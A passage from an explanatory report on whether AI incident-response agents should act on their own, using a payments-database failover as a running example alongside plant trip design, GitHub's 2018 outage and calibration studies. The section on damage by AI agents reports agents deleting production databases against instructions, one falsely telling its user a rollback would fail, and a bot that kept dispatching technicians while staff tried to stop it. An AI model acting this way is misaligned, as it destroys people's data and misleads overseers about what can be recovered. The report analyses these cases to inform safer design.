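If the shop's agent could only fail over, roll back the latest release or call an engineer, and had to stop after one repair, designers would have three choices to consider instead of a million sequences. They could study the consequences of each one in advance. Amazon's agent already works from a list of supported operations. But an agent restricted this way cannot carry out a correct repair that is missing from its list, as happened with the firewall rule in Takayama's test.

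A short list of prepared repairs largely answers the objection about open-ended action and limits what an attacker can provoke. But the agent can still choose the wrong repair, such as a failover when a bad release caused the fault. An unfamiliar incident of the kind that worries Hochstein should go to an engineer because no prepared repair fits it, but the agent has to recognise that. If it mistakes the incident for a failing disk, it will request a failover, and the gate will allow it as long as the four conditions hold.

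## What a needless intervention costs and whether a safe state exists

The gate's four rules will still let some needless failovers through. How many the shop can tolerate depends on how much harm each one does, and the views described so far begin to differ here. Letting the agent act first is reasonable if staff can reverse a needless intervention quickly and cheaply, while the case for asking first is strongest when nobody can reverse it. The plant standards seem to favour acting, since they class a spurious trip as a safe failure, but plant engineers know that these trips are expensive and sometimes dangerous.

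### Spurious trips and restarts in plants

A spurious trip stops production, and the sudden stop and later restart stress the equipment. Lundteigen and Rausand, like Ye, also count operators' loss of confidence and the danger of the restart.

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates accidents at refineries and chemical plants. Its *Safety Digest* on startups and shutdowns cites an industry finding that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation. That figure is old and comes from a 1992 review of large property losses. A 2010 study found that half of all refinery incidents happen during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. If a refinery spends a twentieth of its time in such periods, an incident is 19 times as likely during an hour of them as during an hour of normal operation.

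In 2001, workers at BP Amoco in Augusta, Georgia, tried to start a plastics unit and ran into mechanical problems. An unusually large amount of half-reacted plastic went into a catch tank, where it gave off gas, foamed up and blocked the vent. Twelve hours after the attempted startup, workers were opening the tank's cover when the pressure blew it off, killing three of them.

Idle equipment can be dangerous too. At First Chemical in Pascagoula, Mississippi, in 2002, a distillation column had been out of use for five weeks, and staff believed it was isolated. But steam was leaking through the valves and heating 1,200 gallons of raw material left inside, which decomposed and exploded. The CSB now advises plants to keep monitoring conditions such as pressure in equipment on standby.

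Both accidents, and the third in CSB's digest, the 2008 explosion at Bayer CropScience, are evidence that restarts and idle equipment are hazardous. CSB does not trace any of the three to a spurious trip, but every spurious trip leaves equipment idle and leads to a restart. If each safety function trips needlessly once in ten years, a plant with 50 such functions would average five needless restarts a year.

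Some trips are dangerous immediately. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of an airbag that inflates while someone is driving. Another is a valve that closes on the outlet of a production separator, a vessel that splits the flow from a well into oil, gas and water. The closed valve traps the contents while the well keeps sending more, whereas closing the inlet of the gas vessel cuts off the source of pressure.

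### GitHub's failover of October 2018

A failover can also make things worse in this way. In 2018, one at GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, turned a 43-second network break into a day of degraded service. The failover was triggered by Orchestrator, a program without AI that does for GitHub's databases what the shop's agent would do for the shop's payments. The times and mechanism here come from GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018).

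At 22:52 UTC, during routine work to replace failing optical equipment, GitHub's main data centre on the US East Coast lost its connection to the network hub. Copies of Orchestrator ran at several sites and chose a leader by majority. The leader was in the disconnected data centre, so the copies on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud formed a majority without it. They began making the West Coast databases the primaries. When the connection returned, GitHub's applications immediately started writing to the new primaries.

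The East Coast databases had meanwhile accepted a few seconds of changes that never reached the West Coast. Each coast now held data that the other lacked, so engineers could not safely switch back.

Alerts began two minutes after the break, and by 23:02 the first engineers had found the databases in an unexpected arrangement. By the time database specialists were working out how to recover, the West Coast databases had been accepting new data for nearly 40 minutes, and they decided to keep all of it. This made GitHub unusable for many people, because applications on the East Coast could not work properly when most database calls had to cross the country.

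At 23:19, engineers paused website publishing and webhooks, the automatic messages GitHub sends to other companies' software when something changes on the site. They then restored several terabytes from remote backups, which took hours. By 11:12 the next morning, all the primary databases were back on the East Coast, but dozens of read-only copies were still hours behind, so users could see outdated pages. The copies fell further behind as people in Europe and America started work, and caught up only after GitHub added more servers.

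Engineers returned to the original arrangement at 16:24. They still had more than five million webhook events and 80,000 website builds to process, and about 200,000 webhook messages expired and were lost. GitHub declared the service healthy at 23:03, after 24 hours and 11 minutes of degraded service, about 2,000 times as long as the break itself.

GitHub lost no user data, but staff had to reconcile the stranded changes, including 954 in one busy group of databases. GitHub notes that Orchestrator "behaved as configured". To prevent a recurrence, the company stopped the program from moving primaries between regions.

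The East Coast databases were healthy, so the failover was needless in hindsight, though it could have been right if the data centre had burned down. The shop's ten-second limit on delay would probably not have prevented it, because the West Coast databases were missing only a few seconds of changes. The rule against failovers during planned work would have prevented it if somebody had entered the network maintenance in the calendar. The shop's definition of a safe state also omits a condition GitHub needed, that the applications can work properly with the standby in its actual location.

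### Damage by AI agents

In mid-December 2025, Amazon engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. The engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. A senior employee told the newspaper that AI agents had been involved in at least two outages, both small but "entirely foreseeable".

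Amazon attributes the December interruption to user error. It says a role was misconfigured, which could have caused the same problem with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one region, and no customer asked about it. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It has since required peer review for access to production systems.

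The accounts conflict over the second outage but are compatible on the first, because the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose it. An ordinary script with the same permissions would have deleted the environment only if someone had written that step. Whichever account is more accurate, Amazon's remedy was to involve another person.

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* that a single call to the cloud provider, Railway, removed the database and its backups. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands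 unless someone explicitly asked.

An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Railway, the provider, later helped restore data. Whether the deletion could be reversed therefore depended on what Railway could still recover, which the agent had no good way of knowing.

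An agent can also say that an action is irreversible when it isn't. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted production data and told its user, Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data manually, Fortune (2025) reports. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, along with better rollback. A company should determine for itself which actions it can reverse instead of relying on what the agent says.

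Kiro, Cursor and Replit's product are coding agents with broad permissions, and the Azure and Amazon incident-response agents already refuse to delete things. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a closer match, the incident-management bot of an Australian telecommunications firm. The bot repeatedly sent out field technicians who were not needed, and kept doing so while staff tried to stop it. Nothing was deleted, but switching off the bot could not recover the technicians' hours or the money spent.

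None of these cases shows how often agents cause damage, since successful repairs rarely make the news.

### The outages of November 2026

A necessary action can still bring a system down. On 17 November 2026, an internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified communication failed. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the failure to urgent patching after an October warning about security flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Clayton said that some systems did "not come back up" afterwards. The NSA itself referred to "scheduled routine maintenance".

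*NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the network was working again on the second day, but the agency staggered its employees' arrival because logging in put the heaviest load on it. Like a process plant, a computer network can be most fragile during a restart. *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the network appeared to be fixed by 20 November.

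AI was at most indirectly involved in this. AI tools had helped to find flaws in PHP, but Matishak could not establish whether AI had found the flaw that prompted the NSA's maintenance, and there is no report that an agent installed the patches. Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of the failure of its email and office services on 11 November. The government and the companies affected that month saw no evidence that the outages were connected.

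The NSA's experience is still relevant to the promise by NeuBird's president that an agent can cut a patch rollout from a week to seconds. During a slow rollout, staff can notice that the first machines are not restarting and stop before they patch the rest. A rollout that takes seconds leaves them no time to do that, unless the agent itself waits to see whether the first machines recover.

### Sorting the database agent's options

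*Task-State Governance* (2026) divides actions into three kinds. A reversible action, such as ticking a box on a form before submitting it, can be undone with no lasting effects. A compensatable action has lasting effects that a second action can offset, as when a cancellation follows a mistaken notification. An irreversible action, such as completing a financial settlement, can be neither undone nor offset.

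*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into five classes, R0 to R4, and its gate refers any action in R2 or above to a person before it runs. The class depends on the available means of recovery as well as the command. For example, deleting a file may be recoverable at a company with a backup and a working restore command, but irreversible at a company without them.

The table applies these ideas to the shop.

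| Action | Can staff undo it? | What it affects | How fast harm grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | Nothing to undo | All payments, if the disk is failing | By 50 payments a minute |
| Stop the accounting report | Yes, by running it again | One department | Slowly |
| Roll back the latest release | Usually, unless the release changed how the database stores data | Everyone who uses the new features | Over minutes |
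| Restart the primary | No, but customers can retry interrupted payments | All payments for a short time | At once; a dying disk may not start again |
| Fail over to an up-to-date standby | Easily at first, then only by copying new payments back | All payments | With every payment the standby accepts |
| Fail over to a standby an hour behind | Only if the old primary is still readable | All payments, including the past hour's | At once |
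| Delete the old primary | Only from a separate backup | Every payment not copied elsewhere | At once |

Stopping the report is the action most like closing the valve on the gas vessel, because the shop can leave the report stopped for hours without much harm. No action in the table, including doing nothing, is safe in every situation.

A failover to an up-to-date standby is almost fully reversible at first, but becomes harder to reverse by the minute. GitHub's engineers needed ten minutes to find out what had happened to their databases. In that time, the shop's standby would take 500 payments that the old primary had never seen, and after 40 minutes it would have 2,000. An undo command helps most if the mistake is caught within the first minute or two. The shop should therefore classify a failover by how long it stays easy to reverse, as well as whether it can be reversed at all.

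The shop can also limit how much a single mistake affects. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) tested agents that configure computer networks. Giving them simpler, higher-level commands made them more successful but did not change how often they damaged something else. The underlying network contained the errors by keeping each customer's traffic separate. The pilot was small, with 20 runs or fewer in each condition, but the mechanism is plausible. If the shop split its payments among five databases and let the agent fail over one at a time, a needless failover would interrupt about a fifth of payments.

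Under the cost rule, a smaller or more reversible harm lowers W, and with it the confidence the agent needs before acting.

### STRATUS and its undo rule

An agent could also clean up after its own mistakes. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built such a system for software that runs on Kubernetes, a platform for managing programs across many machines. One agent detects failures, a second diagnoses them, a third carries out repairs and a fourth undoes repairs that fail. The first two can read the system's state but not change it.

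STRATUS measures how bad a failure is with a severity score:

μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive numbers, and a complete crash has infinite severity. Each repair then runs as a transaction, a group of steps that the system keeps or cancels as a whole:

1. The repair agent records the current state.
2. It carries out a plan of at most 20 commands.
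3. If the system has not crashed and μ is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

In one example, the repair agent installs a faulty version of a program. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the undo agent returns the system to 15. In another, moving work off a machine raises severity from 12 to 18, but severity then drops to 9 and the changes are kept. Since no transaction ends with a higher severity than it started with, a series of transactions cannot either. Chen and colleagues call this property transactional no-regression.

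The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing restores the earlier state exactly. To satisfy the second assumption, STRATUS rejects or replaces commands that have no matching undo. For instance, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It keeps a list of its changes and reverses the most recent one first.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on staged failures in live test systems. Using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, it repaired 9 of the 13 failures in the AIOpsLab benchmark, while the next best agent repaired 6. A version that could try only once repaired 2, and one that could retry but not undo its failed attempts repaired 3, because those attempts left the system harder to fix. The test was small, but the gap between 3 and 9 is good evidence for Hochstein's worry about agents that make an incident worse and then try again.

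On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS repaired 9 of 18 failures, compared with a 9.2% success rate for that benchmark's own agent. But in eight of the problems, it relied on the staged fault disappearing when the affected program restarted. A real disk fault or configuration mistake would usually remain after a restart.

Retrying also takes time. STRATUS needed 13.5 minutes on average for the AIOpsLab repairs, long enough for the shop to lose about 680 payments. Newer models may need fewer attempts. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested STRATUS and two coding agents with more recent models on 90 harder problems, and each combination of agent and model repaired between 40.4% and 78.5% of them. An agent that usually succeeds on its first attempt gains less from retrying, so the undo rule mainly limits the damage when it fails.

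But the rule would not catch a needless failover. Suppose the agent mistakes the accounting report for a failing disk and fails over to the standby. The standby is not running the report, so response times recover, the alerts clear and μ falls. STRATUS would keep the change as a successful repair, although the report would have finished by itself in four minutes. Payments interrupted by the switch would count against the failover only if they broke a service commitment or left an alert active when the transaction ended.

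Customers are also affected while a transaction is in progress. If severity rises to 30 and the undo agent brings it back to 15, any payments that failed in between have still failed. The check also misses damage that appears later. Microsoft traced its November outage to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had started to deploy in the summer, and the fix could easily have passed a severity test run straight after the change.

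*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) applies more of its safeguards before the agent acts. Its agents can build a repair only from seven permitted operations, and an ordinary program checks each plan before it runs. This prevents some damage that STRATUS would have to reverse, but a needless restart would pass the check if restarting that program were permitted. *POLAR* (2026) criticises STRATUS because people can examine its undo steps only after the action. POLAR works out the recovery steps first so that an engineer can read them before approving.

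### What undoing cannot recover

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult for application data and for effects outside the system. A payments database involves both. Restoring the earlier Kubernetes settings could make the old primary the primary again, but it would not copy back the payments the standby had accepted.

Reversing an action often requires preparation before the action is taken. Every tool in *CoAgent* (2026) first saves whatever a reversal would need, then makes the change, and includes a script that can reverse it. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool makes a full copy. For a failover, the shop could record the last payment that both copies share, stop the old primary from accepting changes, and prevent other programs from deleting it. CoAgent can't reverse sent emails or completed payments, so it delays such actions until the agents whose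 work takes priority have finished.

Reversing an action can cause new harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restored to an earlier point may write a slightly different request the second time, so outside systems treat it as new. The agent might then send a payment twice or grant a revoked permission again. The survey recommends keeping a record of irreversible effects and reusing the recorded result instead of repeating the request. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any form of rollback.

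Reversing an intervention may not undo its effects if other people have acted in the meantime. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list while exploring a booking system and could not restore the person's place. If the shop sends out goods and reversing the failover then erases the payment for them, restoring the database will not bring the goods back.

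Some failures also continue after their cause is gone. Clark and colleagues stage one in which requests time out after 50 milliseconds and programs retry them up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processing power makes all the requests time out, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the shortage ends. A needless failover could set off the same kind of overload at the shop. Moving the traffic back to the old primary would move the retries with it, so engineers would have to reduce the number of requests before either copy could recover.

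## Whether error rates can be measured and how long to wait

Under the cost rule, the shop's agent fails over on its own once it is more than 85% sure that the disk is failing. That only makes sense if the agent's confidence is accurate. A plant's trip also fires at a threshold, but it acts on a pressure or temperature reading, which engineers can check against a reference instrument.

### How a plant chooses a setpoint

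Part 2 of IEC 61511, as reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, puts the setpoint outside the normal operating range but below the value at which the hazard begins. Designers must also allow for measurement accuracy and the system's response time.

Suppose the gas vessel normally stays below 42 bar, must never exceed 55 bar, and gains 0.5 bar a second in the worst failure. In the Kenexis podcast, Marszal gives a general starting specification of one second for the sensor to respond, one for the logic unit and eight for the valve. The pressure would rise 5 bar in those ten seconds. If the transmitter may read 1 bar too low, the setpoint can be no higher than 55 − 5 − 1, or 49 bar. The vessel's setpoint of 48 bar therefore has 1 bar to spare. A lower setpoint would leave more time in a real failure, but ordinary fluctuations would reach it more often.

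The pressure takes two seconds to rise through the spare 1 bar, so the logic unit can wait that long before it trips. If the pressure drops back within those two seconds, the plant keeps running. There must still be time for the delay as the equipment ages, and the design rule from InstMC, Britain's Institute of Measurement and Control, uses response times at the end of the equipment's service life. If the valve slows by 5% of its original closing time each year, after five years it takes ten seconds to close instead of eight, which leaves no time for a delay.

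### Process safety time

The process safety time is the period between a failure in the process or its ordinary control system and the hazardous event that follows if the SIF does not act. If the vessel's pressure control fails at 42 bar, the process safety time is 26 seconds. Marszal points out that the SIF can't use all of it, because it doesn't act until the reading reaches the setpoint. On the vessel, that takes 12 seconds. In January 2025, the committee for IEC 61511 was planning to base the requirement on a new term, maximum equipment response time, which starts only when the reading reaches the setpoint.

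The delay can be much longer when the process changes slowly. Gould (2025), in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations* (PTQ, *Revamps 2025 Issue*), describes a British refinery that cools steam by spraying water into it from two supplies. If one supply fails, the other can keep the steam at 230°C, as long as the control system increases its flow. An immediate trip would shut the equipment down for a fault the control system could have handled. Recovering from a needless trip could take several shifts, according to Gould.

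The engineers chose two setpoints. When the steam reaches 280°C, a timer starts, and the shutdown valve closes only if the temperature has not recovered within five minutes. At 400°C, the valve closes immediately. The times below come from the PTQ simulations, in which the control system never responds.

| Event | One supply fails | Both supplies fail |
|---|---|---|
| Steam reaches 280°C | 44 seconds | 6 seconds |
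| Steam reaches 400°C | Never; it levels off at 393°C | 3 min 47 s |
| Older pipework reaches its own limit of 280°C | 6 min 56 s | 5 min 6 s |
| Time left for the trip to act | 1 min 12 s | 1 min 19 s |

The sensor, logic unit and valve take 15 to 60 seconds, so both trips should act in time. The delayed trip alone would not have been enough, because if both supplies failed, the timer would start after 6 seconds and run out after 5 minutes and 6 seconds, just as the pipework reached its limit.

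### Why most interventions may be needless

An agent has to infer from indirect signs that a disk is failing, so the share of its interventions that are needed depends on how common harmless alarms are, as with Defender's detections of attacks.

Suppose 1% of the shop's alarms are real, and the agent intervenes in 95% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones. Among 10,000 alarms, it intervenes in 95 of the 100 real ones and 495 of the 9,900 false ones. Only 95 of its 590 interventions, about 16%, are needed.

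The same agent would look excellent in a test where half the alarms were real, because 95% of its interventions would be needed. A company therefore has to know what share of its own alarms are real before it can use a benchmark's accuracy figure. For 85% of the agent's interventions at the shop to be needed, it would have to cut its false interventions from 5% of harmless alarms to about 0.17% without missing more real incidents.

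The agent's confidence should already account for how common real incidents are. If real incidents are rare, ambiguous signs should leave the agent less than 50% sure that it is seeing one, however much the signs resemble a failing disk. The shop needs to know whether the agent makes this adjustment.

### Whether stated confidence matches results

An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers commonly measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They group predictions with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps. An agent that always claims 90% confidence but succeeds half the time has an error of 0.4.

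In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult coding tasks. A second copy of each model examined the finished code and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates also barely distinguished good code from bad. A randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Copies that saw only the task and the existing code did slightly better, at 53% to 64%, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution reassures the model reviewing it. An agent that has just written a coherent explanation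 of an outage may trust it too much for the same reason.

Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But the instruction lowered GPT's estimates for good and bad code by about the same amount. Statistically rescaling the original estimates reduced the error to 0.01.

Rescaling solves only part of the problem. A model that gave every task a 35% chance of success would be well calibrated if it succeeded 35% of the time, but its estimates wouldn't help anyone choose which code to trust. An agent also needs to be able to tell real demands from false ones, because no setpoint can separate failing disks from accounting reports if the agent rates them the same.

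These tasks were hard, and newer models would solve more of them, which by itself would narrow the gap between confidence and success. But other experiments from 2026 also found overconfidence. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks with all three methods of asking for its confidence, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66. Asking for more detail about uncertainty also slightly lowered the success rate, from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with the most elaborate one, averaged over five models.

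Long tasks are also harder to assess, because accurate confidence in each step doesn't show how likely the whole task is to succeed. Suppose an agent is correctly 95% sure of each of ten steps. If mistakes are independent, it completes all ten steps correctly about 60% of the time. If the mistakes all fall in the same few runs, it succeeds up to 95% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* tests four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and finds that their stated confidence does not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over a whole run can also hide overconfidence that appears only in its later stages, when an incident-response agent would normally choose a repair.

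Access to tools does not necessarily help. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) cites findings that agents often trust whatever a tool returns, or overrate their ability because a tool is available. An agent with a faulty disk monitor could therefore become both more confident and less accurate.

Training can turn an agent's confidence into a usable early warning of failure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) did this by rewarding a small model for confidence that matched its eventual results, and the model's success did not fall. But the model mainly learned to predict which tasks it would fail, rather than which attempts at the same task would fail. Such an agent might correctly report that it is bad at diagnosing storage faults but be unable to tell which of two storage diagnoses is wrong.

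The shop can run its own check by recording the agent's confidence before each decision and comparing it with what engineers later find. If the agent reported about 90% confidence that a disk was failing in 40 incidents, and only 24 involved failing disks, its "90%" means 60% at this shop, and the setpoint should use 60%. Safety Sentry's threshold needs the same check because it is also set on a model's own scale.

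### What a clean record proves

Engineers might prefer to ignore the agent's confidence and judge it by its record. Suppose it has intervened n times without a mistake. If its true error rate is e and the cases are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e ≈ 3 / n

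A note to clause 11.9.2 of IEC 61511 (2003 edition, Bureau of Indian Standards reprint) mentions a lower confidence level, saying that experience with a component should be sufficient to support its claimed mean time to failure at a confidence of at least 70%. At 70% confidence, the upper limit on the error rate after n trials without an error is about 1.2 / n.

| Interventions, none wrong | Possible error rate at 95% confidence | Possible error rate at 70% confidence |
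|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 11% |
| 30 | 10% | 4% |
| 100 | 3% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.12% |

The 70% level is easier to reach because it accepts more risk of being wrong. An agent with an error rate at that limit would still have no errors on record 30% of the time. A single error in 100 interventions raises the limit at 95% confidence from 3% to about 4.7%.

A plant can collect this evidence from many identical valves. To show with 70% confidence that a valve fails dangerously no more than once in fifty years on average, the plant needs about 60 valve-years without a dangerous failure, which 20 valves accumulate in three years. The shop has only one payments database. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 15% of its agent's failovers are needless, the shop would need 19 failovers with none needless. At two failovers a year, that would take nine and a half years, and even 70%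 confidence would take four years.

Microsoft's suggested trial of two to four weeks has the same limitation. If the agent makes 20 proposals of one kind in that time and engineers find them all correct, its error rate could still be 14%. That rate may be acceptable for restarting a web server but not for failing over a payments database.

The record also has to include errors that nobody notices at the time. A needless failover can seem to have fixed the slowness, so someone has to examine the old disk afterwards to see whether it was faulty. To find missed interventions, someone has to review the incidents in which the agent did nothing.

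Staged tests provide evidence faster. If the agent catches every failing disk in twelve monthly tests, that is just enough to show, at 70% confidence, that it misses no more than one in ten. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 29 tests without a miss. Testing 29 different faults gives better evidence than repeating one fault, because an agent's failures are often systematic.

### What a model update does to the record

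An agent's clean record applies only to the version that produced it. Similarly, the guidance in Part 2 of IEC 61511 says that a plant's list of approved instruments should include the version of each device, with documented monitoring of returned units. Manufacturers should also assess how modifications affect the device. For a logic unit, whether past experience is relevant depends on the system software, its configuration, the application program and how often demands occur. Even an unchanged controller's record may not carry over, for example if it has run only simple logic and will now do complex calculations.

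When the agent's model changes, n should therefore go back to zero unless someone can show that the change does not affect failover decisions. If the vendor replaces the model every four months, an agent that fails over twice a year will average less than one failover per version, so the shop will learn little about any version from its failovers.

One remedy is to save the evidence from past incidents and test each new version of the agent on all of it before release. If the agent makes no mistakes on 100 saved cases, the shop can put the error rate below 3% for similar incidents, provided the developers have not tuned the agent on those cases. But a saved case contains only the measurements somebody collected at the time. If the new version tries to run a different test on the disk, the saved case can't supply the result.

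Changes at the shop, such as new storage, can also make a record out of date. Plants periodically check their assumptions about failures and demands against experience, and adjust the design if either occurs more often than expected.

### Errors that correct themselves

Even if the shop can't know exactly how reliable its agent is, it can avoid some needless interventions by waiting. The most direct evidence concerns interventions on agents themselves. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, October 2026) introduced ReInBench, a collection of 1,259 traces (records of single attempts at a task) from agents working in web browsers, documents, spreadsheets and other desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark.

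The traces contained 1,403 errors, and the agents corrected 725 of them without help. On desktop tasks they corrected 54.8%, with a median recovery time of two steps and a maximum of 78. On web tasks they corrected 32.8%, with a median of three steps and a maximum of 48. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9% of its errors on desktop tasks, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6%.

A supervisor who interrupted at every desktop error would therefore interrupt needlessly about 55% of the time. At least half of the agent's recoveries come within two steps. If the supervisor waits that long and intervenes only if the error remains, the needless share falls to 38% or less. But when the agent would not have recovered, waiting lets it take two more steps in the wrong direction. Those steps do little harm if the error is text in the wrong field, but waiting is too risky if the next step deletes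 a database.

Duan and colleagues also tried to predict, as soon as an error occurred, whether the agent would recover. Their method combines patterns learned from earlier traces with a language model's assessment of the current one. It scored between 73% and 74% for the three models tested, on a measure that averages over recoveries and non-recoveries and balances false alarms against misses. In about three in ten of the cases the method marked for intervention, the agent would have recovered anyway. The method also missed between 25% and 41% of the errors from which the agent did not recover. Its predictions are better than interrupting every time, but too weak to decide whether to interrupt an agent that is about to do something irreversible.

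Agents that corrected an error did not always complete the task. They completed 60.0% of tasks in which they corrected every error, 18.0% when they corrected only some and 20.6% when they corrected none. Easier tasks may explain part of the difference. Duan and colleagues did not intervene, so the experiment can't show how often help would have worked better than waiting.

### Assistants that step in too soon

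AI models are not good at this kind of waiting by default. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (July 2026), Teo, Jain and colleagues had four models act as teachers while a simulated student, itself a small language model, worked through 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. The teacher saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time, and at each step it could keep waiting or use its one intervention.

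The teachers intervened in 90% of cases, on average after only 18% of the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 intervened in 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone. Gemini 3 Flash intervened less often, in 13% of the mathematics problems that the student would have solved.

Teo and colleagues gave 30 of the brain teasers to human teachers under the same conditions. The teachers intervened 74% of the time and the models 94%. On average, the teachers waited until 74% of the way through, compared with 24% for the models. When the student was going to succeed anyway, the teachers intervened in 37% of cases and the models in 72%.

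When Teo and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to intervene in code debugging only if truly necessary, it still intervened every time, after about 50 characters. When they showed it 300 characters at a time, it intervened after about 300, so it was reacting to the first piece of text, whatever its length.

Extra information had a much larger effect on the models' behaviour. When the teachers saw the full reasoning, the final answer and whether it was correct, they intervened in 54% of cases instead of 90%, and in fewer than 3% of those where the student had succeeded. With partial information, 5.4% of their interventions turned a correct answer into a wrong one, compared with 1.2% when they knew the outcome.

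The comparison is unfair to the models in some ways. They were told to teach, they faced no penalty for an early hint, and they already had the solution. An agent may be more careful about a failover that could cost $90,000. But the teachers became selective when they could see the outcome before deciding, and an agent in a live incident can't. It is safer to put the delay in the ordinary program around the model, as plants do with a timer, than to rely on an instruction to be patient.

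### Defibrillators that wait longer

Medical researchers have tested longer waits directly in implanted defibrillators. An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heart and treats dangerously fast rhythms with rapid pacing or an electric shock. It may treat a harmless rhythm needlessly, sometimes with a painful shock, but if it waits too long during a lethal rhythm, the patient may die.

*Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming* (Moss, Schuger and colleagues, 2012) reports the MADIT-RIT trial, which randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three ways of setting the device and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. None of the patients had previously had a dangerous rhythm of the kind the device treats, so real demands were fairly rare.

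| Setting | When the device treats | Patients with inappropriate treatment | Patients with appropriate treatment | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199 beats a minute; after 1 second at 200 or more | 20% | 22% | 6.6% |
| Higher threshold | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more | 4% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Longer delay | After 60 seconds at 170–199; after 12 seconds at 200–249; after 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 5% | 6% | 4.3% |

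Both new settings reduced the risk of a first inappropriate treatment by more than three-quarters. Appropriate treatments also became less common, but deaths did not rise and patients did not faint significantly more often, as they might have if the devices were missing real demands. Evidently, many of the rhythms that a conventional device would have treated, even those of the dangerous type, ended on their own.

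The risk of death was 55% lower with the higher threshold than with conventional settings. The reduction with the longer delay was not statistically significant. Only 71 patients died in the whole trial, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, and the trial could not establish that needless treatment caused the extra deaths under conventional settings.

Later evidence supports waiting, but it also shows that a delay that is safe on average can fail in a particular device. In the ADVANCE III trial, Gasparini, Proclemer and colleagues (2013) compared defibrillators set to treat after 30 fast beats out of 40 with those set to treat after 18 out of 24. The longer count reduced treatments by 37% among 1,902 patients, with no significant difference in deaths. Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues (2017) described patients whose defibrillators failed to treat life-threatening rhythms promptly. In some,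 the programmed settings had interacted badly with the device's own rules for recognising such rhythms.

### A delay for the database agent

MADIT-RIT's longer-delay setting and the refinery's two trips both wait longest when the signs are mild and act quickly when they are severe. The shop can do the same. If the primary rejects every payment, the failover should start after the one-minute health check, but if the database is only slow, the agent can wait to see whether it recovers.

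At $750 a minute, waiting four minutes costs $3,000 if the disk is failing, while a needless failover costs $90,000. If four minutes were always enough to tell whether the disk was failing, waiting would be cheaper than failing over at once unless the agent was already about 97% sure that it was (90 / 93). Waiting would also be cheaper than waking an engineer, who takes 20 minutes to respond.

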